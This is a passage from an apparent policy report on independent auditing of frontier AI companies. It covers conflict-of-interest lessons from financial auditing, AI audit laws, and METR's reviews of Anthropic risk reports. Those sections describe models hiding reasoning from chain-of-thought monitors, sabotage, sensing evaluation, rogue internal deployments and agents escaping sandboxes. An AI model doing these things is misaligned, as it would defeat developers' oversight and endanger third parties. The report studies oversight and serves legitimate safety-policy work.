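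These pressures affect honest people too. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that unconscious bias causes more bad audits than corruption does. People with a stake in a conclusion tend to read ambiguous evidence in its favour. If that is right, auditors of AI companies are probably more prone to this bias than accountants, since they rarely have a figure as definite as a bank balance to check.

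Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned $52 million from it in 2000, more than half of that for consulting and other non-audit work. A partner who challenged Enron's accounts put both the audit and non-audit fees at risk. Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist, objected to some of Enron's transactions. Enron complained, and Andersen took him off its Enron work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

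EY, the auditor of the German payments company Wirecard, depended on its client more for evidence than for income. Wirecard's fees were a tiny part of EY's revenue, yet EY approved its accounts for roughly a decade. In 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee, without asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money to confirm the balance. An AI auditor who accepts a company's own summary of its computing use takes a similar risk.

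The Boeing 737 MAX went through delegated certification, in which a regulator lets a company's own employees do some of the regulator's checks. Boeing engineers acted on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), while Boeing paid them and managed their careers. A 2020 report by the House transportation committee cited an internal survey from 2016 in which 39% of the engineers in this role who replied said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that the FAA did not fully understand MCAS, the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

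### Remedies and their weaknesses

The mildest remedy is to disclose fees. Listed companies in the United States must separately report what they pay their auditor for audit work and for other services. Enron disclosed the $52 million it paid its auditor months before it collapsed, but the disclosure made little difference. Disclosure can even make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the estimate was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

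Cooling-off periods limit movement between the auditor and the company. Without one, an auditor may go easy on a future employer or judge work they did at the company themselves. California's AB 1405, a September 2026 law that sets up a state register of AI auditors, does more to stop auditors from judging their own work than from going easy on a future employer. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditing firm may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. But the law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can start negotiating as soon as their work on it ends. Earlier drafts banned such a move for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped that. A longer ban would also deter some of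 the few people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them, because it would close off the best-paid jobs in the field.

A cap on revenue from any single client would address Andersen's problem directly. Under EU rules for financial audits, when a listed company provides more than 15% of an auditor's fees for three years running, the company's audit committee must consider the threat to independence, and the arrangement can continue for at most two more years. Such a cap would work badly for frontier AI because the market has so few companies. Even an auditor that served all six companies in the White House pledge, and nobody else, would exceed a 15% limit, since each would provide about 16.7% of its income if they paid equally. A cap would therefore favour large accounting and consulting firms with thousands of other clients, and those firms often want to sell other services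 to the same AI companies.

Taking the choice and the payment away from the company goes further, and it has unusually good evidence behind it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers changed the system in several ways:

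- they assigned the auditors to plants at random;
- they paid them a fixed fee from a central pool;
- they sent other people to repeat some of the measurements;
- in the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment can't show which change mattered most. It also relied on repeat measurements with an instrument, and nobody has an equivalent one for the risk that a model escapes its developer's control.

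With a pool, someone has to set the fee, and if the fee is too low, auditors will do shallow work. If a regulator assigns auditors, whether at random or by choice, it also has to know which ones are competent, and the company loses its say over who sees its secrets. Companies in other industries have resisted losing that choice. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit-rating agencies to certain new securities, because issuers were choosing and paying the agencies that rated them. The final law replaced the plan with a study, and regulators never set the system up.

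Under accreditation, an accreditor checks an auditor's competence and conflicts of interest before the auditor takes on work. This can keep out the plainly unqualified, but the accreditor needs a standard to judge auditors by, and a certificate is little evidence of how an auditor will behave when a large client objects to a draft. The register under AB 1405 is weaker than accreditation. To join, an auditor pays a fee and submits details such as its certifications, a description of up to 500 words and its operating procedure. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

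The last remedy is a body that oversees auditors. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron's collapse, registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets their standards, inspects a sample of their work and can fine or ban them. It inspects the biggest firms every year and most others at least every three years. Listed companies and brokers fund it through fees, so auditors do not pay their own inspector.

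In 2024 inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found that in 39% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors deliberately choose riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. It is unclear whether this shows that inspection works, but without inspections nobody would know the rate. The PCAOB has had independence problems of its own. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, for which it paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the provision did not survive in the Senate.

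A PCAOB for AI would have only a handful of audits to inspect each year, so it could examine each one closely. Its main difficulty would be hiring, since it would compete with auditors and AI companies for the same few specialists, probably while paying government salaries.

### What the law requires

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Must a company bring in an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 1 January 2028 | Yes, every year, if it is a large frontier developer |
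| California SB 813 | Law; criteria for verifiers due by 1 January 2028 | No |
| California AB 1405 | Law; register due by 1 January 2029 | No, but anyone who sells a covered audit must register |
| New York RAISE Act | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code, published July 2025 | Yes, for model evaluations, with exceptions |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Yes, every year |
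| California Assure Act | Proposed bill | Yes, with auditors placed inside the company |

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its audit clause closely resembles one in California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York dropped an audit requirement from its RAISE Act.

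The Illinois General Assembly let the company choose its auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that hires a few specialists could meet this requirement. No official approves the auditor in advance, so the company is the first to judge whether the auditor is competent.

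Under the Act, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make any payment depend on the audit's result. These rules would stop an auditor from owning shares in its client or working for a success fee. The auditor must also describe its procedures for managing conflicts of interest and disclose any conflicts its staff have. But the Act has no cap on fees, no cooling-off period and no requirement to change auditors after a set number of years. It also doesn't expressly stop the auditor from selling consulting to the same company. A court might decide that a big consulting contract is a "financial interest", but otherwise a firm could do both jobs for one client, as Andersen did for Enron.

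The Act requires the company to publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and to send the copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. This stops a company from hiding a bad report. But the company makes the redactions, which may protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify them only as far as those concerns permit. The officials receive the redacted version, and the clause that lets them request access to the report also allows redactions. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to have one sometimes, but the Act gives them no clear right to demand it.

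The Act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A company must "annually retain" an auditor from 1 January 2028, the day its duty to have a framework begins, so the first reports may not appear until well into that year or later.

Neither of California's two laws on AI auditors requires companies to use one. Governor Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The first, SB 813, creates a category of "independent verification organization" for auditors that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. It expressly does not require any developer to engage such an organisation or undergo an audit (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency must write the application rules and criteria by 1 January 2028, but the law sets no date for approving the first organisation.

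SB 813 became weaker as it went through the legislature. An early draft gave a developer with a certified model a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Legislators reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut. In the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. That seems right, since a company should not be able to gain immunity by paying an auditor it has chosen, but it also removes the main reason for a company to volunteer. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the June 2026 draft would have created a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems. In the final law, the agency consults working groups about standards, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods.

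AB 1405 is stricter with auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit in California without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work or audit a company when an interest or relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their judgment. They must keep their evidence for ten years and may not punish employees who report misconduct to the state. The audit report must describe any material gaps in the access they received, which gives an auditor some protection against a company that withholds records. But the report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

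Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplication, but a board with no particular knowledge of AI would handle a complaint about a frontier audit.

The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to have independent outside evaluators test a model, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of evaluating models and suitable information security. A company may skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. A public call that stays open for 20 business days counts as an adequate search. A company that finds no evaluators must allow for the added uncertainty when it assesses the risk. This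 exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but the company judges who is qualified, and one that does not search very hard could use it often.

The FRONTIER Act would go further than any of these. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set up two levels of checking. A developer counts as "large" if, over the previous three years, it has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It would have to hire an outsider every year to audit its compliance with its own framework, under rules on competence and financial interest much like those in Illinois. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, and a licensed verification organisation would also assess whether its framework, governance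 and safeguards are adequate.

The Department of Commerce would license these organisations. Each would have to report its funding and demonstrate its independence from the AI industry. If the department applies the independence requirement strictly, it may have trouble finding applicants, because many evaluators rely on AI companies for access and computing credits. The department would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short of the required level of safety, unless the organisation could show that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to document the problems they find, and perhaps also to pad their reports with minor warnings to protect themselves.

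OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment. It had also supported both California laws. Uniformity may be one attraction, since the bill would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the sponsor's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would displace, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. So the bill would replace the Illinois audit with a more demanding one for the biggest companies, but if Congress later weakened the federal version, the states could not easily restore their own rules.

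The bill is unlikely to pass in this Congress. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The newest proposal, California's Assure Act, would place third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). The idea resembles Dario Amodei's September suggestion and raises the same doubts about impartiality. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than the FAA did, but their knowledge did not help enough because Boeing employed them. An embedded AI auditor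 would be in a much stronger position if someone other than the AI company paid the auditor's salary and decided on promotions.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has required AI audits in hiring since July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144. The law covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates. Under city rules, an auditor is not independent if it helped develop or use the tool, or has a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor.

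The main calculation is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer can post that figure and keep using the tool.

Few employers have posted audits or notices. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports, or fewer than 5%, and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer with no posted audit might have no such tool, might have decided that its tool is outside the rules, or might be ignoring them. *Null Compliance*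 calls this situation, in which someone looking at the website can't tell which explanation is true, "null compliance".

The city did little to find out. In December 2025, the office of New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of the city department responsible. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When state auditors tested the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

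Some of these failures would be less likely with frontier developers. The Illinois duty depends on computing power and revenue, so a company has much less room to decide that it is exempt, and there are so few large developers that a missing report would be obvious. The auditors' behaviour may be a better warning. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in the city's audits for *Auditing Work* (2024). They concluded that the law had left key terms, including what makes an auditor independent, so unclear that auditors, vendors and employers ended up defining them in practice. Edelman found something similar in employment law decades earlier, and Illinois has left "financial interest" and "demonstrated competence" open in the same way.

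### Industry's objections

AI companies and business groups make several objections to mandatory audits, and some are partly right. Cost is the weakest objection for the biggest companies, because a $1 million audit is trivial compared with their revenue. It is a stronger objection for smaller companies. A company that only just met the FRONTIER Act's thresholds might earn about $17 million a year, and a $1 million audit would take 6% of that. But the same company would be spending at least $333 million a year on developing AI, and the audit would add at most 0.3% to that.

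Duplicate audit requirements could cost more than any single audit. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the two California laws because they would create a separate state system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Legislators have partly addressed this concern. Under SB 813, the agency must accept audits prepared for similar requirements where it can, and Illinois will let a company comply through a federal rule instead if that rule requires equivalent audits. Registers also cost public money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, estimated that running California's would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

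Trade secrets are a more serious worry. An auditor that works for every leading developer depends least on any one of them, but it would also hold sensitive details about them all and be an attractive target for spies. Illinois lets companies control how auditors handle documents, and it exempts auditors' working papers from freedom of information requests if the state obtains them. These precautions seem adequate for most documents but work less well for what auditors remember. A firm with several AI clients would therefore need separate teams, which is hard when so few people are qualified.

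The best objection is the shortage of auditors. According to Citizen Portal, a website that reports on government meetings, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because the field had no objective standards or professional frameworks for judging auditors, and warned that registering auditors without them would breed distrust. Critics with no commercial interest in avoiding audits make a similar point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, objects that the audits proposed in the blueprint rely on methods that do not yet exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest, but calls assessing AI systems an open technical and policy challenge.

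Supporters reply that a profession grows once there is demand for it. Rob Eleveld of the Transparency Coalition, who testified for AB 1405, compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses depend on. Few firms will train frontier AI auditors while no one has to hire them, so waiting for a mature profession could mean waiting indefinitely. But New York City shows that a mandate can also produce superficial audits that few people read. A sensible compromise would be to require audits of the few largest developers first and have a public body inspect the early ones. Illinois has adopted the first part, with audits beginning a year before California's register has to open, but the Act does not provide for anyone to inspect the auditors.

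## Carrying out an audit and judging its report

An auditor looks for the evidence behind a company's claims and publishes a verdict. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best-documented attempts to do this at a frontier developer. They are narrower than a full audit, but METR has published enough about its methods to show how most of the steps work.

### From a claim to a finding

The auditor first lists the company's claims and splits each into checkable parts. For example, the claim "We monitor how our staff use unreleased models" has at least three parts: the monitor covers every route staff can use to reach a model, it catches most of the behaviour the company worries about, and someone acts on its alerts. A company could cover every route and still fail at the other two.

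Some claims are too vague to check. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers objected to the claim that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks, because Anthropic had not made clear which tasks counted as complex. They suggested stating how long a task would have to be to qualify. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that what companies say about losing control of AI is mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove, so outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence. That seems right about the state of the science, but an auditor who finds that a claim is too vague to test still helps readers who had taken it at face value.

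Next, the auditor finds the evidence for each claim and identifies which pieces would change the conclusion if they were wrong. METR sends the company an "assurance checklist", a set of assumptions to confirm or deny in writing. One is that the company has not trained the model in a way that hides a dangerous ability. Another is that it knows of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent. METR also asks the company to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knows an answer is wrong can object.

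The auditor then repeats some of the company's tests, and should choose which ones. Such testing is not always worthwhile. METR considered running its own examples of AI misbehaviour through Anthropic's monitors, but dropped the idea because the examples did not match what the monitors were designed to detect. It had to rely on Anthropic's evidence that the monitors were accurate.

The auditor also compares the written policy with records and interviews. If the policy requires the safety team's approval before anyone uses a new model, the auditor can compare the approval dates with those in the server logs and ask engineers what they do when an approval is late. It helps to interview people who have not seen the company's official answers. METR got permission to do this in 2025. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately,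 but it had completed only one interview by the time it published.

The company reads a draft of the auditor's report before publication. It should be able to correct facts and point out secrets, but not to change the verdict. A factual correction can still shift the verdict, so the auditor should record what changed and why. In 2026, METR published two reviews of a report by Anthropic, one of the version it first received and one of the revised version. It recommends reading the first review.

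The published report should then state what the auditor examined, what the company withheld and how much confidence the conclusion deserves.

### What a sample can show

Auditors rarely have time to examine every decision, so they take a sample. Suppose a company made 200 release decisions in a year, counting every new model version, added tool and change to a filter, and 10 of them broke its own rules. The auditor picks 30 at random. The chance that the first one is clean is 190/200. If it is, the chance that the second is clean is 189/199, and so on. The chance that all 30 are clean is

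(190/200) × (189/199) × … × (161/171) ≈ 0.19

The auditor therefore finds at least one violation with a probability of about 81%.

That chance of finding a violation is decent, but it depends on how common violations are. If only 2 of the 200 decisions broke the rules, it falls to 28%, which is a problem when a single bad release could do great harm. Even if 17 decisions had broken the rules, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them about 6% of the time. An auditor who finds no violations in the sample can therefore reasonably report that violations probably affected fewer than one decision in ten, but not that the company follows its rules.

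The 81% chance also depends on the auditor recognising every violation in the sample. An auditor who recognises only half of them has about a 55% chance of finding at least one.

If the company picks the 30 decisions, the figure means nothing, because it can choose all 30 from the 190 clean ones. A random sample from an incomplete list has the same problem, because it can't include violations involving anything the list leaves out, such as models that only staff use.

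A list can be incomplete by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

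Auditors can also pick the riskiest decisions, as American inspectors of financial audits do. This finds more problems per day of work, but it cannot show how common problems are in the company as a whole. Careful auditors would use both methods and report the results separately.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was practice for the "affirmative case" that the company's policy then required for more capable models. The report argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. It used "sabotage" to mean a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe.

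METR began its review on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October. METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that the model was below an autonomy threshold. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into the model.

The most useful discovery came from a follow-up question. Developers look for signs of bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn not to write it down. Anthropic first answered on the checklist that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts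 of its report. The first answer was not necessarily dishonest, since Anthropic may not have looked closely until METR asked.

METR's objections fell from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant, a few of them new. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought the model could in theory have misaligned motives that never appeared in its written reasoning. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism, but they credited the exercise with changing Anthropic's account of the threats and supporting changes to training that would make a model's reasoning easier to monitor.

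The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), was published in March and covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again shared the unredacted report and a draft internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. The work took weeks. METR reviewed a version dated 11 February and a revised one it received on 3 March.

Private evidence moved METR's opinion in both directions. Anthropic had scanned the tasks it used in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for any that might encourage it to seek power. After seeing more of the results, METR downgraded one objection from significant to minor, even though it learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, which Anthropic had then given a basic human check. Anthropic also admitted privately that an experiment testing whether the model could carry out a suspicious side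 task unnoticed was flawed, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had uncaught errors.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its two major objections were that Anthropic had not properly examined whether the model noticed it was being tested, and that the company's main evidence for a limit on the model's abilities was a small survey of its own staff. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

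The next review, in May, found more problems with the staff survey. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR had some non-public material and could also use what it had learned in an earlier review. It found that the survey was too small, that its questions were poorly asked, and that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

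METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its case. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. Anthropic prepared a revised text, and METR published an updated review alongside the original. A company can therefore reach the right conclusion about a risk through a poor argument, which matters because Anthropic could use the same argument for a stronger model.

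In August, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of its models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). METR reviewed the part of that month's report on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. It published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

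Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This time the non-public evidence made things look worse, because examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

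This is the least reassuring of the agreements, because capabilities change faster than any other part of the argument and Anthropic is trying to increase them. If the models are safe mostly because they are not yet capable enough to do serious damage, the verdict will no longer hold when they improve.

Anthropic's clearest change was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that this access had started. The October reviewers did not have it because METR had agreed to their review before the announcement.

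METR had much more information for its next project, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study lasted 11 weeks, from August to October. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team saw internal results for unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks.

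This access exposed a gap between Anthropic's public and private statements. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public report of August described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was defensible, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the estimate was to two. A doubling of the pace is a threshold under the policy Anthropic adopted in July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

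### Four companies' internal use of AI

A review of one company's report starts from the claims that company chose to make. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR instead put the same question to four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The question was whether the AI agents working inside each company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

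For the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each company also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public facts could appear in the public report, and then wrote the public report.

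METR grouped the evidence into means (whether the agents could take harmful actions), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would let an attempt succeed). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

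METR is unusually open about the report's weaknesses. Any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR also decided which redactions were important enough to mention. Although it takes no fee, it needs good relations with the companies to be invited back. Partly for this reason, it avoided comparing them and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

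METR's agreements with companies differ a good deal in how much control the company has over the published text.

| METR's work | The company's control over the text | How it used that control |
|---|---|---|
| METR on sabotage, October 2025 | Review before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement | Made no changes |
| METR on four companies, May 2026 | No right to approve the report; could redact or anonymise its own non-public information | Companies removed some supporting detail |
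| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, October 2026 | Could veto the review or redact any part | Redacted nothing; suggested minor edits |
| METR on the pace of research, November 2026 | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic could have blocked the highly critical October 2026 review but let it through unredacted. In November, METR controlled its own conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to leave out most of the best evidence for them. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster, which is plausible for this subject. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. As auditors get deeper access, more of what they learn will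 probably be secret, and readers will have to take more on trust. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible, so that people can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

### Before each release or on a calendar?

An audit before a model's release can still prevent harm, because the company has not yet sold the product and a bad finding gives it a reason to wait. After the release, customers depend on the model, and the company cannot take back any weights it has published.

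But launch schedules leave auditors little time. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for a pre-release evaluation published in September. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. METR called the assessment preliminary, which seems fair.

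Some evidence about a model becomes available only after its release. In both the March and May reviews, METR was more willing to accept Anthropic's conclusion because the model had been in public use without showing dramatic new abilities. Without that evidence, an auditor reporting before launch would have had to be less confident.

An audit that waits for a public release can also come too late. The risks in the Frontier Risk Report come from models used inside the company, possibly long before customers see them. Anthropic's August report covered an unreleased model that its staff were already using heavily, which an audit tied to releases would have missed.

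Audits held on a fixed schedule avoid the rush before a release and can cover the whole company. METR designed the Frontier Risk Report to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies released. But the findings of scheduled audits go out of date. The October 2026 misalignment review appeared 97 days after the date of the models it assessed. A company that knows the schedule could also launch its riskiest product just after the auditors leave.

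Brundage and colleagues propose regular reviews, with another after each release or serious incident, and this is probably the best arrangement. The schedule should also include a short check on the day a new model becomes available to most of the company's staff, because many of the internal risks begin then.

A short check only has to establish whether the last full audit still applies. Anthropic's risk report for Opus 4.6 made this easier by listing the assumptions under which its conclusion would extend to later models. METR wanted to add the assumption that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, possibly with weaker safeguards.

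Evaluators who work inside a company all year could notice such changes as they happen. Anthropic has begun to try this with METR. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they have less than the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September.

### Questions for a reader of an audit report

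Most people who read an audit report will never see the evidence behind it. These questions help to judge how far to rely on one:

- Which claims did the auditor test, and were they precise enough to turn out false?
- Who wrote the standard, and did the auditor say whether it was good enough as well as whether the company met it?
- What dates and models does the report cover, and does it include models that only staff use?
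- If the auditor took a sample, who chose it, and how did the auditor know that the full list was complete?
- Which results did the auditor reproduce, and which did it take from the company?
- How many employees did the auditor interview, who selected them, and had they already seen the company's official answers?
- What did the auditor ask for and not get?
- Could the company edit, redact or block the report, or withdraw without anyone knowing? Did it use any of these powers?
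- Does the conclusion depend on evidence that readers cannot see?
- If the auditor calls the risk low, is that because the safeguards work or because the model is not yet capable enough to do much harm?
- Would the auditor's methods have detected a high risk if there had been one?
- What did the company change as a result, and has anyone checked that it did?

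## Deciding which incidents must be reported

Auditors check a company's claims at a time agreed in advance. When companies must report incidents, regulators can learn about failures that nobody thought to check for, whenever they happen. How much regulators learn depends on which events the law requires companies to report.

### From hazard to harm

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) divide the path to an accident into stages. A hazard is a flaw in a system. It becomes a situation when the system meets conditions in which the flaw could matter. If something then goes wrong, the event is a near miss if it hurts no one and a harm event if it does damage.

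Suppose a company tests AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) in a sandbox (a computing environment sealed off from the internet). A software flaw in the sandbox is a hazard. The company creates a situation when it runs agents that are good at hacking in that flawed sandbox. If an agent gets out and an engineer stops it before it touches anyone else's computers, the company has had a near miss. If the agent breaks into a hospital's records before the engineer stops it, the company has caused harm.

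Requiring companies to report only incidents that cause harm gives a regulator few reports, mostly about events that would have reached the news anyway, while requiring them to report hazards as well would overwhelm it with ordinary software bugs. Near misses, which fall between the two, show that a defence failed in practice and usually leave time to fix it.

The point at which an incident should become reportable also depends on what the reports are for. Wei and Heim distinguish between learning from past failures and holding companies responsible for them, and find that few systems do both well. A close call can be as useful for learning as an accident, but punishment normally requires that someone was harmed.

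### How many near misses there are for each serious harm

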